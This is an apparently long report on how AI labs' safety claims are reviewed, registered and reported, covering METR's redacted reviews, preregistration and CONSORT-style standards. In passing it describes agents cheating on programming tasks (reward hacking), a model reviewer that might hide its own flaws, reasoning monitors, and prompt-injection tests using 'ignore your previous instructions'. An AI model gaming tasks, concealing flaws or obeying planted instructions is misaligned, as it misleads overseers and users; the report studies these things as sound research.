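Outsiders can't repeat METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the redacted text explained how Anthropic had sped up its research, publishing it might cause the acceleration that the assessment was meant to track. But the same details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic also had a business reason to withhold them. McCandlish acknowledged this commercial value and the difficulty that the redactions created for anyone checking METR's work. As Brinsa reports, METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

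Anthropic's rights over METR's text have varied from one review to another, as has the material METR could examine.

| METR's review | What METR examined | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February section on automated research (May 2026) | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| August section on misalignment (October 2026) | The internal version of the report only | Redact or veto | No redactions, but minor wording changes |
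| Acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

METR publishes a redaction statement with its reviews so that readers can tell these cases apart. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It gave a more reassuring statement for its pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), reporting that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

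A statement that a review has no redactions can still mislead readers who don't know how much the reviewers saw. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had no redactions, but the reviewers had only one document to work from. They said so at the start and called their review "relatively lightweight". The November assessment was heavily redacted but drew on far more evidence.

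A veto is harder to detect than a redaction, since a vetoed review never appears. During the review of the February report, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if no review had been published. METR said that Anthropic held the veto because the two were still piloting the process, and that METR wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

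Reviewers can also judge whether the lab redacted the right parts of its own report. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR did not do this for the February section on automated research, which had no marked redactions. That section did rely on non-public tests and survey responses, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published them.

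Labs sometimes fix a problem before METR's review comes out. In March 2026, METR dealt with this by reviewing two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. If METR reviewed only the improved version, readers would never learn about the mistake, and criticism of the original alone would soon be out of date.

METR did the same in May. Its original review of the section on automated research listed the miscounted survey response as a significant issue. The updated review dropped this criticism and reported no issues with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It was more favourable partly because METR assumed Anthropic would make a correction that it had not yet published. METR advised readers to use the original review, which covered the report as METR had received it, and promised another review if the published changes differed from the expected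 ones enough to affect its opinion.

### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August assessment of misalignment risk. The company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and Anthropic published it in the report.

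It opens with a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic relied on a mechanism to keep certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
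- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers could not have learned this from the rating "low" alone. On the IPCC's agreement scale, this disagreement would have been a reason to lower confidence. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail.

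The conflict of interest is worse than the usual one, in which a reviewer may want to please the company. The section is about whether Claude models have hidden flaws, and a Claude model with such a flaw might also hide it in the review. The favourable verdict is therefore weakest as evidence if the models do have hidden flaws. The criticisms are more useful because they are specific, they go against the company's interest, and an outsider with the same access could check them. Using a model as the reviewer also has an advantage, since a human couldn't have searched that much internal material in 24 minutes.

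A review like this could help an outside auditor decide where to look, but it can't replace the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can demand an external review of these reports. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not demanded one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

### Labels for how deeply outsiders looked

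"Independently reviewed" could describe a careful reading of one document or an 11-week review inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. At higher levels, auditors have deeper access and rely less on the company's own statements. The proposal treats AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

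Deception is a fair test of the scale because current reviews are not designed to withstand it. After its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. In the 2026 assessment, Anthropic could still decline individual requests for data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled METR. But these reviews offer less reassurance to a reader who distrusts the company than to one who assumes good faith, and a low assurance level would indicate this.

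An assurance level shows how much the auditor could find out, not whether the system is safe. A thorough audit might find a high risk that a superficial one would miss. The level also doesn't show how much of the evidence is public. METR had much better access for its November assessment than for its October review, yet readers can check less of the reasoning behind the November assessment. A lab that cites an outside review could give both the assurance level and the redaction statement, so that readers know what the reviewers saw and what they had to leave out.

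## Registering a study before its results are known

An outside reviewer who arrives after the tests can't easily tell which results the lab would have published if the numbers had come out differently. If Larkspur's makers had counted obeyed instructions in five ways and reported the lowest count, every number they published could still be correct. Registration limits this kind of selection by having researchers record a dated plan before they know the results.

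If a study isn't registered in advance, researchers can measure many outcomes and report only the one that worked, try several analyses, or keep collecting data until the result looks good. This need not be dishonest, because each choice may seem reasonable at the time, but each one makes a chance finding more likely.

Suppose an update to Larkspur changes nothing, and the company tests 20 independent safety measures for an improvement at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive, an apparent improvement that isn't real, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company published only the "significant" measure, Larkspur would appear to have become safer. If it had named a single main measure in advance, the chance of a false positive on that measure would have stayed at 5%. Testing the data at five evenly spaced points as they are collected, and stopping at the first significant result,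 also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 14%.

### Trial registries, preregistration and Registered Reports

In medicine, registration is often a legal duty. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Researchers who register a trial there must give its purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). The primary outcome is the main result on which the trial will be judged. A 2007 law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Posting results matters because researchers often leave negative results unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant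 trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

Psychologists preregister mostly by choice, posting their hypotheses and analysis plans on sites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. Many took an interest after 2011, when Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics attributed his results to practices such as running multiple analyses and selecting data. According to *Study preregistration*, much of mainstream psychology used similar methods, which was more uncomfortable.

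A Registered Report commits the journal as well as the researchers. The journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal then agrees to publish the results, even disappointing ones, provided the researchers follow the plan. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) trace an early version of the format to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s.

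### What happened when researchers registered their studies

Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

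Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

But all the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials, because the share using a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop.

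Comparing studies from the same period avoids some of these problems. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. They think a plausible reason is that Registered Reports have less publication bias, fewer false positives or both. However, researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt.

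The difference is smaller in comparisons that include ordinary preregistration. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons that grouped preregistered studies with Registered Reports. In the first, positive results made up 64% of that group and 79% of other studies. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. With preregistration alone, a journal can still reject a study because its result is dull, which may partly explain why the difference is smaller.

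A registered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the final report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made that comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. Authors had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. This is called outcome switching, and all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that forbid it, CONSORT. The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

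Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change, since researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan. They also declared two outcomes that they had added at the end of their own study.

### A paper on rigour that misdescribed its own plans

In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues. Several laboratories discovered new effects and tried to reproduce one another's findings, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. Protzko and colleagues concluded that the result "justifies confidence in rigour-enhancing methods". The Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, publicised the paper under the title *The reforms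 are working*.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect could change it, not to measure replicability. They also found that the project's researchers had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although their paper said they had.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation that lasted more than seven months, according to Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" and the selection of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

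The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration needs checking, because researchers can register some analyses and then base their headline claim on others. It doesn't show that the effects failed to replicate or that the reforms don't work. The critics could make their case because the researchers had left a record of their original plans.

### Registered tests of AI systems

The thresholds in safety frameworks are only partly like registered pass marks, because labs can reword them, as Anthropic has done, and choose the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported substantial regressions in two groups of tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. Staff read samples and concluded that faulty grading might explain much of the decline. OpenAI then said it would drop both groups of tests from future cards until it had improved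 them.

OpenAI declared the change and gave its reasons, so it would meet Goldacre and colleagues' rule. But OpenAI describes no similar review of the tests on which the model had improved. If people look for grading errors only in bad results, the remaining results will be too favourable even when every error they find is real. A registered plan could prevent this by requiring staff to read the same number of samples from every test.

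Registered safety evaluations appear to be rare. One example is OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4, which Williams and colleagues registered on OSF with the scoring rule and three hypotheses. The primary hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, and the second was that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult prompts. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit found none.

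They filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. One was a typo that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than its rival, so a low number supports the simulation.

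| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with the errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The primary hypothesis failed at every stage. The second passed at the usual 5% significance level only with the April forecasts, and correcting the errors brought it close to failing. Williams and colleagues report this in an appendix, and write that the final result on the second hypothesis "should not be described as confirmatory" because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Without the registration, readers might have seen only the last row, and not learned that the forecasts made before release had failed both tests.

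OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), was less careful. It describes the predictions as preregistered but omits the failed primary hypothesis and the April amendment. It emphasises the categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, on which the simulation was "substantially better than baselines". Nobody could have identified those categories before the results were in. Someone who read only the announcement would reasonably assume that the registered test had succeeded.

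Registration was more useful in a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work relevant to making viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks in eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

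Other analyses looked more worrying. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Pooling all the tasks in one model gave an estimated improvement from AI of about 1.4 times, with wide uncertainty. A campaigner could have emphasised the cell result, and an AI company could have emphasised the primary one. Hong and colleagues reported both and labelled the pooled analysis as post hoc, meaning they devised it afterwards.

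Registering a safety study differs from registering a drug trial because an AI company usually hopes to find no difference, while a drug company usually hopes to find one. A small study can easily miss a real difference. In this trial, so few novices finished all three tasks that the data were consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A safety study's registration therefore needs to fix the sample size and state the smallest increase in risk the study could detect.

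### Whether the plan really came first

A registry proves when someone filed a plan, but not that they hadn't already seen the results. This is a bigger problem with AI than with drug trials, because anyone with access to a model can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it the next day. The real rates already existed inside OpenAI when the team filed its April forecasts, so readers have to trust its account of who had seen them.

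Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. This is meant to keep researchers who label data with AI from adjusting the prompt until the labels support their theory. In one task, models had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been almost none. Some prompts and settings still produced a false finding. When Thomas and colleagues repeated these on the next model released, the false finding disappeared in 73.9% of cases, so the protection is partial. They then registered their own experiment, and six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on the next.

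The same idea would suit safety tests. An outside evaluator could register a plan before receiving access to a model, and a lab could do so before the final round of training.

Another weakness is that outsiders may be unable to check a study's protocol. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents working on programming problems they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's own repository, fixing the sample size, primary outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for each hypothesis. That is more detail than many registrations contain. But Vaid plans to release the protocols only with the published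 article, so outsiders can't yet compare them with the results. Even after the release, the repository's dates will be weaker evidence than a registry's time stamp, because a researcher who controls a repository can rewrite its history.

### Objections to registering safety tests

Red-teamers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. A plan that listed every attack in advance would stop them from following up surprises, which is often the most valuable part of the work. A team can still register how many hours it will spend, what access it will have and what will count as a success, then label whatever it finds as exploratory.

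An exploratory finding can also become the hypothesis of the next registered test. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's note in the shared record barely reduced copying, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. In another, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. The two experiments differed in other ways, so Vaid registered a third to compare notes and chat warnings directly. Similarly, a red team that finds a new jailbreak could register a test of how often it works on fresh requests.

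Published test questions may also end up in a model's training data, and a good score may then reflect memorized answers. Most of a plan can be public without this risk, because knowing it would not help a model pass. For example, Larkspur's makers could announce that they will plant 2,000 hidden instructions, test the release version with its safeguards on, and delay the launch if it obeys more than ten.

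The company could keep the 2,000 instructions secret and publish a hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. When the company later releases the file to the public or shows it to an auditor, anyone who sees it can recompute the hash and confirm that the instructions haven't changed. If the file is short enough to guess, the company should add some random text before hashing it.

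However, sealed plans give companies a new way to report selectively. A company could publish hashes of ten plans with different pass marks and open only the one whose mark its model met. A registry would need to show how many plans the company had sealed and when it must open each one. If a test is too dangerous to publish at all, an auditor could hold the files and report whether the company followed its plan.

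Labs also release models quickly, so writing a new registration for each one might delay a launch or become a formality. OpenAI evidently filed its registration close to the release. Williams and colleagues say they filed on March 6, before the release, but the system card is dated March 5, which time zones may explain. A lab could avoid the rush with a standing plan that applies to every new model until the lab publicly amends it. OpenAI's April amendment left the categories, hypotheses and scoring rule unchanged, so much of the plan could be reused for the next model. Outside evaluators can register a study without knowing the release date. Thomas and colleagues wrote rules for which future models would qualify, registered them on March 25, and ran the test when the first qualifying model came out.

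## Reporting standards in medicine and in AI evaluation

A registered plan is useful only if the final report is detailed enough to compare with it. Since the 1990s, medical researchers have addressed this problem by writing reporting standards, which list the information a report should contain. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials. An international group of researchers and journal editors published the first version in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version. It opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

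AI researchers have recently started writing their own reporting standards, partly modelled on CONSORT. AI labs are free to ignore them.

### What a CONSORT report contains

The 2025 checklist has 30 items, from the trial's registration number to its limitations. Several address ways a report can mislead readers without containing a false statement.

In medicine, a trial's flow diagram accounts for every participant. It shows how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment, how many the main analysis includes, and why the others are missing. Suppose researchers assign 200 people to a drug and 200 to a placebo, but leave out of the analysis 40 people who stop taking the drug because of side effects. Of the remaining 160, 120 recover (75%), compared with 130 of the 200 on the placebo (65%). But if none of the missing 40 recovered, the recovery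 rate among everyone assigned to the drug was 60%, lower than the placebo's.

Tests of AI systems can lose cases in the same way. Larkspur's makers say it obeyed 9 of 2,000 hidden instructions. Suppose that in 800 of those runs, Larkspur crashed or never opened the page with the instruction on it. It would then have obeyed 9 of the 1,200 instructions it encountered, a failure rate of 0.75% rather than 0.45%. The published sentence would still be accurate, but a flow diagram would show the 800 lost runs.

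CONSORT also requires researchers to explain how they looked for harms and to report all the harms they found in each group. The method matters because asking every patient about headaches will turn up more headaches than waiting for complaints. In an AI test, the counterpart to a harm is any unwelcome effect the test wasn't designed to count. For example, a filter that stops more attacks may also block more harmless requests.

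Another item requires researchers to report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses. The outcome switching that Goldacre and colleagues found in leading journals would break this rule. CONSORT allows such changes, as well as dropouts and small samples, but requires researchers to disclose them.

### Whether endorsement by journals improves reports

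Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, but this can mean as little as recommending it in their instructions to authors. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Endorsing journals did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain properly how researchers kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get.

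None of these evaluations was an experiment, so any better reporting in endorsing journals may have been due to stricter editors rather than the endorsement. Three of the five authors lead the CONSORT group, but they still concluded that reporting remained inadequate and that journals had done little to enforce the standard.

Later experiments tested whether journals could do more to improve reporting. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) had journals email some peer reviewers a list of ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly. Published papers in this group adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% without reminders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second trial, on papers describing plans for trials, found almost no difference (46.1% with reminders and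 45.6% without).

Their participant figures show why the flow diagram is useful. They randomised 510 papers in the first trial but could analyse only the 243 that were published. Losing over half the papers could have distorted the result, but readers can see that the two groups lost similar shares, because 47.7% of papers in one group and 47.6% in the other were published.

A more demanding check worked better. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at one journal in which someone with expertise in CONSORT read 12 papers and told their authors exactly what was missing. The revised papers adequately reported an average of 7.01 out of 8 core items, compared with 5.68 for 12 papers that went through ordinary peer review. After adjusting for how complete the papers were at the start, the estimated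 gain was 1.43 items, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 2.58. This estimate is rough because the trial was small and the researchers had to fill in scores for six papers that the journal rejected.

The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper. At that rate, checking 40 tests in a system card would take about 58 hours, which is little work compared with running them.

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends CONSORT to trials of medical AI, such as software that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. It adds 14 items to the 2010 version. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the combined list. But only 20% of the trial reports stated which version of the algorithm was used. A hospital reading one of the other reports couldn't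 tell whether the product on sale was the version tested.

Only 3 of the 52 journals in that review recommended or required CONSORT-AI. Trials in journals that required ordinary CONSORT met a median of 92% of the items on the combined list, compared with 82% in journals that required neither standard. This is consistent with requirements improving reporting, although better journals may also attract better-reported trials.

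### STREAM for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a checklist for the documents in which labs report tests of dangerous capabilities. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) related to chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| STREAM group | What the report should include | Closest part of CONSORT |
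|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Background and objectives |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, how the grading rules were written, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Definition of outcomes |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out its full ability | The treatment as actually given |
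| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Results for each group, with their precision |
| Baseline | How well people did, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison | The comparison group |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, the time available to interpret results before release, and any notable disagreements | Interpretation and limitations |

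STREAM's summary checklist has no counterpart to the flow diagram, so a lab could leave out failed runs and still meet every criterion. The checklist also has no separate item for changes made after testing began, though it covers whether the lab registered in advance what would have changed its conclusion.

STREAM is stricter than CONSORT about reporting disagreements. A criterion like STREAM's would have required Anthropic itself to disclose the internal dispute over its August risk rating. Readers learned of that dispute only from Claude's review.

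STREAM also lets a lab leave sensitive details out of its report, since a full description of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. The lab must give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers can't check the details, but they know that someone outside the lab has seen them.

### What three model reports left out

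In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the labs could not have been following it. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and the overall comparison counted 23. Sixteen of these were met at least in part by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full by at least one. No report met the other seven.

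Individual tests did worse than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The best-reported test in Anthropic's document met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19. The labs could therefore improve their reporting a good deal by copying one another.

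Google reported Gemini's scores accurately but compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not whether the scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini had outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

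None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted labs to explain how results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. OpenAI's pass marks in the later GPT-5.6 card also help more with single tests than with the overall judgment.

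All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably have scored some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The results cover three reports from spring 2025, so they are a better guide to what labs tend to omit than to how the labs currently rank.

Chemical and biological risk may also be the area that least needs standards. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues identified 74 claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and traced them to 22 unstated requirements. The requirement on biological and chemical capabilities accounted for 29 of the claims, while fairness accounted for only one. For emotional dependency, they looked for a measurable model behaviour and instead found an intention to do further research.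 That is a planned claim under this report's definitions. STREAM's first version doesn't cover emotional dependency.

### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM concentrates on the test, but readers also need to know about the people who ran it. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards in 2025 to record this context. McCaslin and colleagues say the cards cover matters such as the computing resources and data available to the assessors and any independent review of their work. The cards also cover the assessors' conflicts of interest. Access belongs on such a card because it varied so much between METR's reviews of Anthropic.

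Studies in medicine suggest that conflicts of interest can bias results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide that accompanies the checklist, cites a review in which industry-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions. In another analysis, trials with a high risk of influence from an industry funder exaggerated treatment effects by 12% on average. In AI, most of the results in a system card come from the company that sells the model, though these figures may not apply to AI evaluations.

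Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a public database that automatically flags gaps in reporting. (Their Evaluation Cards are separate from EvalCards, a 2025 proposal.) The database covers 5,816 models and 101,843 results according to the abstract, or 101,955 results according to the main text. It attaches four signals to these results.

| Signal | What it checks | What the researchers found |
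|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes basic settings needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description is filled in for each benchmark | The median was 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark |
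| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% of the 181 groups of scores from several organisations did |

The missing settings include the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Both can change a score, so an outsider who reran the test without knowing them might get a different result and not know why. The comparability threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements between organisations could be due to chance.

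The median completeness score of 10.7%, or about 3 of the 28 fields, probably understates current practice because it partly reflects what the database could collect. The researchers had matching documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so for the other two-thirds the database lacked its main source for many of the fields. Another field stays empty unless a developer volunteers the information.

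The reproducibility figure has a similar weakness. The database copies scores from leaderboards, which may omit a setting that the lab stated in a long PDF. Having to find the PDF would still inconvenience readers, but that is a different failure from never disclosing the setting.

Evaluation Cards give no grades or pass marks. In the simpler of two display modes, a reader sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Such a sentence is more useful than an overall percentage because the reader learns what to ask the lab for.

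### Two audits of published claims

Two researchers went further in 2026 and checked the claims themselves. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. Overall, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and 41.8% fell in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

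In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could validate claims using only the material released with them. Of 61 claims, 21% were directly verifiable. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what was needed to repeat it.

| | Mahule | Chaudhury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 412 | 61 |
| Documents | 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests many models on common benchmarks | 16 public documents from 12 model developers |
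| Rubric | Three-point scale of support | Six fields on reproducibility |
| Main result | 38.1% well supported | 21% directly verifiable |

Combining these figures would be misleading. Adding the counts gives about 170 of 473 claims, or 36%, but that number wouldn't measure what either researcher was studying. Suppose Larkspur's makers publish a careful account of their test but keep the 2,000 instructions private. One rater could reasonably call the claim well supported, while another would find that no outsider could verify it directly. The documents also differ, since HELM's reports come from people testing other organisations' models, while Chaudhury studied disclosures by the developers. Because Mahule's sample is almost seven times larger, the combined figure would mostly reflect Mahule's result.

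The smaller audit is also less precise. If its 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 13% to 33%. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure. These intervals account only for sampling error, and a stricter or more lenient rubric could move either result much further.

Using different methods, the two audits both found that outsiders can't confirm most of the sampled claims from public information. Neither audit's figure is the share of claims that are true. Mahule's lower figure for safety claims is consistent with Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument that the most consequential claims tend to be the hardest to reproduce.

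### When a complete report describes a weak test

The main objection to these standards is that they measure reporting, not the quality of the test. Larkspur's makers could report the model version, the safeguards, the grading method and the uncertainty, and account for all 2,000 runs. If every hidden instruction was a variation on "ignore your previous instructions", the test would still show almost nothing about a skilled attacker. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality, and McCaslin and colleagues say much the same about STREAM. Stanford HAI wants readers to ask whether the test supports the claim, and neither standard settles that question.

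Complete reporting makes a weak test easier to recognise. A sample of Larkspur's hidden instructions would expose the problem at once, so the lack of sample questions in all three model reports is more serious than it sounds. Labs worry that published test material will help attackers or leak into training data, but Reed and colleagues point out that a single question, with the most sensitive details removed, carries little of either risk.

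In its o3 report, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. On that test, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill. Experts could work this out because OpenAI had disclosed the format, but an ordinary reader would have had no reason to suspect it.

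There is also weak evidence that poor reporting and poor research go together. In Blanco and colleagues' trial, the six papers that the journal rejected after review initially reported an average of 2.68 of the 8 core items adequately, compared with 5.23 for the other 18. But the sample is tiny, and editors may have rejected some papers because of their reporting.

A more practical danger is that companies will advertise a high completeness score as if it were a safety rating. Publishing a list of missing items, as Evaluation Cards do, makes this harder than publishing a total. Longer checklists won't solve the problem. According to *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, a commentary in *The BMJ*, the CONSORT checklist grew from half a page in 1996 to 12 pages in the detailed 2025 version.

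CONSORT's biggest advantage over its AI counterparts is that journals can refuse to publish a paper. In 2004, a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would consider only trials registered before the first participant enrolled, and registrations rose substantially. Researchers had to comply because they needed the publications. AI labs publish system cards on their own websites, where no editor can send them back for missing details.

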